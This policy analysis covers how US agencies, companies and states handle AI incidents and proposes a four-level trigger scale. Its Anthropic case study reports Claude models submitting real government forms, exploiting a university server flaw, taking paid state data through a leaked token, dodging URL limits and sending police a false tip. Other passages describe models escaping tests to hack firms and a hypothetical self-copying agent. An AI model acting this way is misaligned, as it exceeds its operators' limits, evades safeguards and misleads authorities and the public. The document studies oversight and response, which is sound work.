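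None of the incident annexes in FEMA's 2023 operational plan is about AI. The Future Society, a nonprofit that helps officials prepare for AI emergencies, writes that "no federal plan governs what happens" when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. That claim is slightly different, because a model can become dangerously capable without harming anyone, and a much weaker model can still cause an accident. The government may have classified plans for AI incidents, just as it has secret directives on terrorism, but most state officials and companies could not use such plans.

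The general federal rules still apply to incidents involving AI. Presidential Policy Directive 44 allows the President to name a lead agency for any incident. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies would have the same tasks as in any other cyber incident. If someone used a model to help create and release a dangerous virus, HHS would lead the medical response. The arrangements are least complete when the AI system itself is the problem, because no annex assigns the work of finding out what the system is doing, stopping it and checking whether copies are running elsewhere.

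| Arrangement | Date | Main function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Advises agencies to include AI in their response plans |
| Workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology | May 2026 | Advises, by gathering ideas for future guidance |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Commits companies to safety measures of their own |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Advises the President and collects reports from companies |
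| Justice Department task force | November 2026 | Investigates and enforces the law |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 2026 and 2027 | Require companies to report to the state |

### The AI Action Plan and the NIST workshop

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for "mature federal capacity" to respond to AI incidents, on the grounds that AI systems will sometimes fail and that planning can limit the damage to critical services. The administration wanted agencies and companies to add AI to their existing incident response doctrine, and did not propose a separate system.

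The plan gave most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. According to the instructions quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to work with industry so that standards, response frameworks and the equipment of incident response teams cover AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", sets of tools that a team can take to the site of an incident. The plan also called for changing the playbooks that CISA writes for federal agencies, so that an agency's head of information security would consult its chief AI officer.

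An AI annex would fit this approach well because annexes are part of existing doctrine. But the administration did not ask FEMA to write one, and NIST cannot direct other agencies in an emergency.

NIST held a workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026, ten months after the plan came out. NIST's work was still at an early stage. Raunak and Cihon of NIST asked participants whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were different from others. They proposed treating attacks on AI systems separately from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, which will concentrate on national security and public safety.

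Several speakers thought much of the existing guidance would apply to AI incidents. According to the program, NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline", though he expected some decisions to be harder. Responders may have to choose between stopping an agent mid-task, going back to an earlier version of a model, and cutting off a database that other systems need. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the usual stages of a response still apply, but said AI agents expose a weakness in each one. To contain an agent, for example, responders need to limit its permissions, because isolating part of a network may not be enough.

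Most of this advice is for the organisation that runs the AI system, which would normally act first. It would also help a federal lead agency, but somebody would still have to choose that agency.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. Super Intelligence, or SI, is now the administration's official name for all AI. Trump called the agreement a "constitution" under which companies would police themselves and said it was "morally binding", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

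The accord covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These measures could prevent some incidents, and an auditor may notice a problem that a company has missed. But they do not assign anyone to handle an incident that has already spread beyond the company. They are more like safety inspections of an oil tanker than the Coast Guard's response after the tanker runs aground.

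### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, a task force of senior officials whose duties include putting the accord into practice. Its chair may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the AI task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department. The Vice President, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). A group this senior can probably get the attention of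 any department or chief executive, but none of its four leaders runs an agency that usually manages domestic emergencies.

The Force also has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its members can use the powers of their own agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. But as a group, they cannot order a company to shut down a model the way an On-Scene Coordinator can order a shipowner to stop a leak.

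The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. By then it is supposed to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

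The review could still lead to the choice of a lead agency. In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) write that the review will reportedly consider how companies report AI incidents and how the federal government should respond to them. This is an opinion article, so it is fairly weak evidence of what the Force will recommend.

Michael is responsible for building a system for AI companies to report problems. Stan says it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. This is the nearest thing to a federal AI incident desk. Its value will depend partly on whether someone answers at night and whom that person calls next. The National Response Center is useful in an oil spill because an On-Scene Coordinator is waiting for its reports, and an AI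 reporting system needs someone in that role too.

CISA already helps the victims of cyber incidents, so it might seem an obvious choice for part of that work. However, it was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the Force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Trump said the Force would coordinate the government's engagement with critical infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA already does much of this with infrastructure companies.

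Leaving CISA out makes some sense, because it is short of staff and the Force's main task so far is to recommend policy. The omission matters more for incident reports. If a company tells Michael's office that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, the hospital will need CISA's help. Obama's cyber directive includes a duty to notify other agencies, which should bring CISA in if the officials who receive the report recognise it as a cyber incident.

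Clayton also shares responsibility with Sean Cairncross, the departing National Cyber Director, for a working group on the accord. Cairncross's successor could take over the work, but the change comes in the middle of the 120 days.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in November 2026. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

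Prosecutors can help in a response by getting warrants, preserving evidence and stopping a criminal who is using a model to attack other people. They can do less when a model malfunctions and nobody has clearly broken the law. The new task force strengthens the investigation of AI incidents, but no agency is assigned to help the victims, as CISA is in cyber incidents.

The close link with the Force could also make companies more careful about what they report. A company that tells the Force about a serious mistake may reasonably expect the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to hear about it. Clear rules on how the government can use the reports would help, especially for incidents a company discovers itself.

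### Where reports go under state law

State laws contain the strongest duties to report AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

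New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

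California has assigned AI incidents to an office that manages wildfires and earthquakes, so its staff know how to organise an emergency response. But SB 53 mostly requires the office to receive reports and publish anonymised summaries. The office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to. New York's financial regulator is experienced in supervising and fining large companies, but has much less experience of running emergency responses.

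The Future Society writes that "reporting is not response". An agency that receives reports can look for patterns, warn other companies and punish those that fail to report. An agency that leads a response has to make decisions without much of the information it needs. It may need to tell hospitals to disconnect a system, send engineers to a data center, or decide which of two departments gets the only available team of specialists. A report can start that work, but the agency also needs staff, authority and money.

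Chris Meserole, who directs the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, wrote in the program for the NIST workshop that people often confuse information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and so risk designing systems that do not suit their purpose. For example, companies may share early suspicions freely if they stay confidential, but write much more cautiously to a regulator that can fine them. Responders need those early suspicions too during an emergency.

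### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

These arrangements had their first public test on October 9, 2026, five days after Trump announced the Force. That day, the AI company Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models during evaluations and internal use. Some of the actions involved federal, state and local government websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour into four categories. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes many of the details:

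- Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. This generally happened when the instructions for a test were ambiguous, or when an error in the setup kept Claude from using dummy forms.
- When a public tool on a university's website returned an error, Claude found a software flaw that let it run commands on the university's server.
- Claude Mythos 5 needed data for which a state agency charged a fee. It learned that the agency's public dashboard gave an access token to every visitor, requested one and took the data without paying.
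- Several models used URL shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. Anthropic had set the limit partly to stop models from sending harmful commands to websites.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. It left the name and contact fields empty. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators.

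A Claude model also submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the State Department's public website. A department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | A model submits one visa application. |
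| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip. |
| August | A model submits 19 more visa applications. |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the false tip. |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police. |
| October 8 | Anthropic tells the State Department about the visa applications. |
| October 9 | Anthropic gives the Super Intelligence Force details of the incidents and publishes its report. The Force announces that companies must report incidents. |

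The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. A reporting deadline like California's, which begins when a company discovers an incident, could have shortened only the last nine days, so better monitoring would have made more difference.

State law probably would not have required a report either. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, and the false tip caused none of these. Federal guidance from October 2026 has a broader term, "SI control incident", but it does not create a legal duty to report.

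Each agency involved dealt with its own part. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police officials met Anthropic's representatives and that the department told the company to strengthen its safeguards. The State Department found out what had happened to the visa applications. The Force told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected organisations, and to help anyone the incidents had harmed.

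The Force's leaders then addressed all AI companies, writing that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, work with the owners of affected systems and cooperate with law enforcement. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they added. As Curi and colleagues pointed out, the leaders did not explain how they would enforce this or what penalties a company might face. The Force cannot create a criminal penalty by issuing a statement. Congress created one for oil spills, and a person in charge of a ship who fails to report a spill can go to prison for up to five years.

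The demand is still of some use, because there are only a few frontier developers and they have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. A company that hid a serious incident would also risk an investigation by one of the agencies whose heads lead the Force. The demand probably has less effect on smaller companies, which did not sign the accord and may not know whom to call.

Anthropic did most of the technical work itself. It built a tool to detect and block such behaviour, and reported that in testing the tool blocked every case the company had described. It stopped running some public evaluations, moved others offline and put its internal agents on systems with less internet access and closer monitoring. The company that runs the models is well placed to do this, much as BP was best placed to find the equipment to close its well. But the government also depended on Anthropic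 for nearly all its information about the number and severity of incidents. The Force's leaders did not mention in their statement any federal agency that would check that information.

Anthropic and the Force also described the events differently. The company reported "minimal real-world impact" and considered these cases less severe than incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The Force wrote of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a false visa application can be serious even if nobody processes it. In other kinds of emergency, the lead agency would normally be the main public source on what had happened and whether people needed to act.

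The lack of a lead agency did little harm here because the activity had stopped before the government learned of it. If a model had still been submitting forms, the State Department and the Philadelphia police could each have blocked them on their own websites. CISA could probably have warned other federal agencies to check their sites, but there was no plan for Anthropic to call CISA.

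## What would count as an AI incident, and what would trigger a federal response?

The federal government has defined one kind of AI incident, the control incident, in which an AI agent exceeds the limits its operator set. It has not decided how serious any AI incident must be before federal agencies respond.

The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026, a week after Anthropic's disclosure. NIST took part through its AI center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

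### Control incidents and near-misses

A control incident happens when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or keep humans in charge of it. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

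An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. When an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, which is called prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they do not count this as a control incident. They treat a model deliberately built to misbehave on a secret signal the same way.

A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might find an open route to the internet, and a monitor might stop it before it gets out.

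The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that moves money, contacts strangers or operates machinery without permission may cause only a control incident.

The visa applications that Claude sent to the State Department fit the definition fairly well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one and submitted it. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to do this. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a harder case, because Anthropic had not explicitly prohibited submitting forms. Someone would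 have to decide whether there was an implicit rule against it, and whether one false tip is "significant".

In its own announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents slightly differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under that wording, an agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a test system might not count, though it clearly would under the joint definition. The joint definition is better for early warning because it covers failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

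### What the practices leave open

Most of the practices are ordinary precautions. Companies should give agents only the access they need, watch what they do and have a quick way to stop them. They should also rehearse for incidents, preserve evidence and check their controls before restarting an agent. The agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions about pausing and restarting projects, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

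The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, and meanwhile ask each company to set its own criteria and scores. This is reasonable for managing an incident inside one company, but it makes it hard for a federal official to compare reports from two companies, because one company's "high" may be another's "medium".

The ninth practice is to notify the government. Hoefer writes that the agencies have created channels for companies to share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. CISA is the natural one of the three to call for help, since its normal work includes assisting civilian victims. The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system would give a company with an urgent problem a fourth possible federal contact, and the company would also have to consider its duties under state law.

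### Four kinds of AI emergency

An AI annex might cover more than control incidents. At its May 2026 workshop, NIST also considered attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunction (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divides incidents more simply into intentional and unintentional ones.

Sorting emergencies by the work they create is more useful for planning a response than sorting them by intent. Intent matters to investigators, but it is often unclear at the start, and two accidents can need quite different responders. The table groups emergencies by the work they create and compares each type with existing plans.

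| Type | Example | Who already deals with the consequences | What existing plans leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control incident | An agent in testing breaks into another company's network | FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies, if it endangers computers or information | Stopping the agent and searching for copies |
| Malicious use | Someone uses a chatbot to help plan a biological attack | HHS for medical care, FBI for the investigation | Finding other people who have misused the model in the same way |
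| Theft of a model | A foreign spy copies a frontier developer's best model | FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies | Dealing with the stolen copy after the break-in is over |
| Failure inside a critical service | An AI system that helps run a power grid gives bad instructions | The department responsible for the service, such as Energy for power | Warning other services that rely on the same model |

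An AI-assisted biological attack is the clearest case of an emergency that existing plans already cover. HHS would lead the medical response under the Biological Incident Annex, and the FBI would look for the attacker. Patients would need the same treatment whether the attacker had learned the method from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so a separate AI plan for the same outbreak would mostly add another lead agency.

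The AI developer could still help by preserving the attacker's conversations for investigators, checking whether other users had asked for similar help, and blocking the method that got past the model's safeguards. Other developers would need a warning because their models might have the same weakness. An AI annex could assign this work to an agency that supports HHS and the FBI.

The risk is real enough to plan for. Carey (2026), in *GAO*, reports that all four major chatbots the audit office tested generated plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid. A senator plans a hearing on the subject in January 2027. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so these tests are better evidence of weak safeguards than of an imminent attack.

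The cyber arrangements also partly cover theft of a model. They work well for finding the intruder and repairing the network, but securing the network does not stop the thief from running the copied model anywhere, without the developer's safeguards. The arrangements may also fit badly when a rival copies a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions through ordinary accounts, because there may be no break-in.

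If an AI system fails inside a hospital or power company, the people who normally run that service should respond first. They know how to switch to manual operation, and the public mainly needs the service back. A separate AI response is useful when the same model fails in several places. The Energy Department might see a problem with electricity and HHS a problem with hospitals, and neither would necessarily know that the power companies and hospitals had bought the same product.

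The types can also overlap or change. A thief could use a stolen model to attack a bank, and an apparent control incident could turn out to involve an attacker's hidden commands. A trigger that depended on choosing the right type would therefore be slow.

### What can officials see early?

Officials usually learn the final harm too late to use it as a trigger for a federal response. At the NIST workshop, Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* presented a five-level scale that experts had used to judge AI risks. The lowest level covers minor injuries or losses under $10,000. The third starts at one death or $1 million in losses, and the highest at more than a million deaths. The scale is a sensible way to compare possible disasters or describe one afterwards, but nearly everything would look negligible on the first night of an incident.

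A better trigger would use facts that a company or victim can often establish within hours. The most useful are whether the activity has reached anyone else's systems, whether it has stopped, and whether the company can prove it. Officials should also ask whether lives or essential services are in danger. These questions work for every type of AI emergency. For example, a developer can't shut down a stolen copy of its model, so a theft would rank high even before anyone used the copy.

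Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in its guidance on incident response. It judges AI systems by how well people can see what they are doing and contain them. It warns that an organisation without this knowledge may not grasp the scope of an incident and may shut down far more than it needs to.

Officials can also use what was known about a model before the incident. Many frontier developers test new models for dangerous capabilities and plan stronger safety measures for models that reach certain levels. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that this practice could help China carry out the prevention and warning phases of its emergency system. In the United States, the test results would help officials judge whether an early report should trigger a federal response, because an escape by a model that can break into well-defended networks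 is more worrying than the same escape by a weak customer service model.

A dangerous capability should not trigger an emergency response by itself. Developers release new models every few weeks, so treating each strong test result as an emergency would keep responders constantly activated. Test results are better used to decide how quickly to act when something goes wrong.

### A possible set of trigger levels

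The following scale is a proposal that no agency has adopted. It is based partly on the nuclear emergency classes, which operators can declare before any radiation escapes.

| Level | What people can observe | Who declares it | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, notice | A control incident or near-miss stayed inside the company's systems, and the company can show that it has stopped | The company | The company sends a written report within days |
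| 2, alert | An AI system has caused unauthorised activity or harm outside the company, or the company cannot rule this out. The activity has stopped | The company or an affected organisation | The company calls a federal duty officer within 24 hours and warns those affected. The usual agencies help them |
| 3, emergency | The activity continues, nobody can show that it has stopped, or someone has stolen a highly capable model | The duty officer. A senior official confirms or cancels it within four hours | A Unified Coordination Group meets, and specialists start work |
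| 4, national emergency | The conditions for level 3 apply, and many lives or several essential services are in danger | The head of the lead agency, until the White House confirms or cancels it | The President considers further steps, including a Stafford Act declaration |

The 24-hour and four-hour limits are judgment calls, and exercises would probably show that some need changing. Declaring a level would start work and bring people together but would not give any agency new legal powers.

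The scale has only four levels because each has to change what people do. According to the 2016 *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, the cyber severity schema gives agencies a common view of an incident's severity and urgency, how senior the coordinating officials should be, and how much to invest in the response. An AI scale should do the same, since a level that didn't affect the response would only give officials more to argue about.

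Companies declare the lower levels because, like nuclear operators, they usually know first. But a developer has commercial and legal reasons to play down a serious incident, as BP did with the size of its oil spill. An affected organisation should therefore also be able to declare an alert, and the duty officer should be able to declare an emergency without the developer's agreement. After that, only federal officials should be able to lower the level.

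For this to work, the duty officer needs the authority to act alone. HHS decides when a disease outbreak counts as a biological incident after consulting other agencies, and a similar consultation over an AI agent could take most of the first night. Letting one person act for four hours limits both the delay and the damage from a bad decision. The main objection is that a fairly junior official could alarm financial markets with a mistaken declaration. The first declaration should therefore stay confidential unless the public needs to take precautions, but the risk doesn't justify waiting overnight for a cabinet secretary.

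### Incidents with an unknown cause

Many incidents will begin as unexplained failures. In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, CISA's acting director said nobody had linked a Federal Aviation Administration ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off, to a cyberattack. He urged organisations to prepare for every kind of technology failure (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). No public evidence links the ground stop to AI either, but it is a good example of an emergency in which service has to be restored before anyone knows the cause.

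For nuclear incidents, the government presumes terrorism until the Attorney General rules it out. It would be a mistake to presume in the same way that AI is involved in a computer failure. Such failures are common and many organisations now run AI systems, so AI specialists would spend most of their time on faulty updates and broken cables. The presumption could also take the lead away from the agency that knows the affected service best.

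It would be better to set the level by the effects and whether the activity has stopped, and to leave the affected service's usual lead agency in charge. Responders should ask early whether an AI system had access to whatever failed. If one did, they should save its records before restarting it and call the AI duty officer. The AI specialists can then work beside the existing responders, as the FBI and CISA both start work on a cyber incident before anyone has identified the attacker.

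The duty officer would also need to compare reports from different services. Strange errors at one hospital are a matter for that hospital, but similar errors at three hospitals and a water company that all use the same model should trigger an alert, even if no one can explain the errors yet.

This approach also avoids a weakness in using the October definition as a trigger. To know whether an agent's actions were uninstructed, investigators have to rule out an attacker, which can take weeks. Responders need to stop the agent whether or not an attacker is behind it. The distinction is useful later, for learning from the incident and fixing the right problem.

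### A minor case: the visa applications

On this scale, each visa application would be a level 2 alert, because the model had acted on a government website outside Anthropic's systems but was no longer submitting forms. Anthropic would have called the duty officer within 24 hours of noticing, and the officer would have told the State Department. Nobody would have convened a Unified Coordination Group, because the forms were incomplete and officials never processed them.

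A prompt alert after the first application in May would have taken a few telephone calls, and might have led Anthropic to fix the problem before the other 19 in August. But a trigger only helps if someone detects the incident, and in this case someone would have had to notice the first application.

The number of reports could be a bigger problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations and websites. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. A thousand over three months would be about eleven a day. A staffed desk could handle that many calls, but senior officials could not meet about each one, so level 2 should stay routine.

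Some of the alarms would be false. Chris Painter, who heads the AI evaluation organisation METR, testified to Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The October guidance advises against relying on AI monitors alone. At level 2, a person at the company should check the monitor's evidence before calling, since a 24-hour limit leaves time to do so. If an incident might still be going on, the company should call first and check afterwards.

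### A severe case: a model that copies itself

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 p.m. on a Friday that an agent in testing has copied its own model to rented servers at another company. The developer stops the original agent but does not know whether other copies exist. At midnight, two hospital networks lose access to their patient records, and nobody knows whether the two events are connected.

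This could become a loss of control incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. But at 9 p.m. nobody can tell whether the consequences will be catastrophic. There are no injuries and hardly any financial losses, so the incident would be at the bottom of Thompson's scale.

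The incident would immediately be a level 3 emergency on the proposed scale, because nobody can show that the activity has stopped. The duty officer would call in specialists and contact the company that owns the servers. The specialists would already be at work by midnight, when the hospitals called CISA. A separate team would at first handle the hospitals' problem, and the two teams would compare evidence. If they found a link, or if more hospitals failed, the head of the lead agency could declare level 4 without waiting for proof of how the agent had caused the failures.

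The alarm might also be false. An engineer might have made the copy as a backup and forgotten to tell anyone, and the hospitals might have installed a bad update. To compare the risks using invented figures, suppose a false alarm at level 3 costs $2 million in staff time and disruption, and waiting until morning in a real emergency adds $200 million in damage. Declaring the emergency is then worthwhile if the chance that it is real is above about 1 percent, where the expected costs of acting and waiting are equal.

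Drastic measures require a higher chance of damage to justify them. If shutting down every server that might hold a copy would cost $100 million and prevent the same $200 million in damage, the chance of that damage would have to be above 50 percent. It might need to be higher if hospitals used some of those servers. Officials should therefore be quick to declare an emergency but much more careful about what they shut down. If a declaration automatically shut systems down, duty officers would rightly hesitate to make one.

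Frequent false alarms also lead people to stop responding to alerts. A level 3 declaration could lapse after three days unless a senior official renewed it, and the agency could publish how many of its declarations were unnecessary. If none were unnecessary, the threshold would probably be too high.

Officials might find it harder to declare this emergency over than to declare it in the first place. Coast Guard officers can inspect a beach for oil, but investigators may never be able to prove that no copy of a model is running anywhere. Officials would need to agree on a lesser standard, such as finding no activity for a set number of weeks after searching the most likely places. They could then lower the response level while a smaller team kept looking.

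## What powers and money would the lead need, and what legal form should the assignment take?

A lead agency in an AI incident would have to answer calls at any hour, get records and answers from the developer, bring in experts and contain the system. It might also need to reach the companies whose servers the system runs on, warn the public, work with foreign governments and decide when the emergency was over. Federal agencies can do most of this today if the developer cooperates, but much less if it refuses. An AI annex would not fix this, because an annex cannot create legal powers.

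| Task | Federal power today | Must the developer agree? | Closest equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receive notice at any hour | Agencies can take reports, but no general federal law makes developers send them | Yes, apart from duties under state law | National Response Center, for spills |
| Obtain logs and question staff | Investigators can use warrants and subpoenas if they suspect a crime | Usually, if nobody suspects a crime | NRC inspectors at nuclear plants |
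| Bring in experts | Agencies can send their own staff and hire contractors | Only for access to its systems and engineers | Coast Guard Strike Teams |
| Contain the system | CISA can order civilian agencies to act, but can only advise companies | Usually | On-Scene Coordinator's orders to a shipowner |
| Reach cloud providers | Agencies can ask, or get a court order | No, but the provider usually must | On-Scene Coordinator's power to direct everyone at a spill |
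| Warn the public | Agencies can publish warnings and send alerts | No | Nuclear and weather emergencies |
| Work with foreign governments | The State Department, FBI and CISA all have foreign contacts | Only to share some confidential information | Treaty on early notice of nuclear accidents |
| Declare the incident over | The lead can end the federal response but cannot keep a model switched off | Yes, for any delay in restarting | On-Scene Coordinator, after consulting governors |

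### Notice, records and experts

Setting up a telephone desk is easier than making sure that companies call it. CISA already runs a round-the-clock operations center, and another agency could set one up fairly cheaply. The Super Intelligence Force demands reports but has no penalty of its own for companies that fail to make them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026).

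*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a fuller system, modelled partly on aviation and nuclear power. Developers would prepare a "national security case" for each frontier system before releasing it. If an event later weakened a claim in that case, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the event, so that the agency could coordinate containment. The agency could then obtain information to investigate the incident, and could demand better security from all relevant developers.

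That order of events suits an investigation better than an emergency. Responders need information on the first night, while the system may still be running. They would want records showing what the agent did, which passwords and accounts it held, and which other systems it could reach. They would also need to talk to an engineer who could explain those records. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to map every channel through which an agent could copy its own model. A company with such a map could give responders a list of places to search, but it has no federal duty to prepare the list or hand it over.

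The FBI needs evidence of a crime to get a warrant, and CISA can use its own subpoena power only to find out who owns a vulnerable system. The NRC has broader access because reactor operators must admit its inspectors as a condition of running a reactor. AI developers need no federal licence, so the nearest substitute is a promise of access made in advance. Federal agencies could write emergency access into their contracts for AI services, and the standards due under the White House accord in January 2027 could also include it. Both routes would be quick, but neither would cover companies that don't sell to the government and haven't signed the accord.

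The government can legally hire whomever it likes, but expertise may still be hard to find. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, found that technical knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies. The government does have teams that can respond to a break-in. The FBI's Cyber Action Team can deploy within hours, and CISA has its own threat-hunting and incident response teams, according to the federal *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024). These teams know networks well, but working out why an AI model acted as it did, or whether it might do so again, takes other skills.

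Developers already bring in some outsiders, but Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established incident response firms. A lead agency would probably want people from both. It would also need to settle their contracts and confidentiality terms beforehand, because a developer could reasonably refuse to open its systems to someone who might soon work for a competitor.

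### Containment and cloud companies

The largest gap in the lead's powers is that it could not make a company switch off a model. The Kill Switch Act would fill much of that gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Under the bill, DHS could order a developer to shut down or limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that ignored the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and one that had not built a way to shut its model down could face up to $2 million a day. CISA would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

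The government has already taken a model offline by a less direct route. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

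This precedent suggests that officials can sometimes act against a model in an emergency without a new law. But the export controls also cut off many American users whom the department did not want to restrict. They probably would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, where the company was running the models itself in a test and no customer was involved. Emergency economic statutes such as the Defense Production Act might give the President more options, but Congress did not write them to stop a running AI system.

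A shutdown order to the developer does not stop a copy running on someone else's servers. Roll Call describes the bill's orders as applying to a company and its own model, so it is unclear whether DHS could use them against a cloud provider that was unknowingly hosting a stolen copy. Cloud providers can usually suspend a customer who breaks their terms of service, and most would presumably do so if CISA called with good evidence. Suspension would be harder if the provider doubted the evidence or the suspected customer was a hospital.

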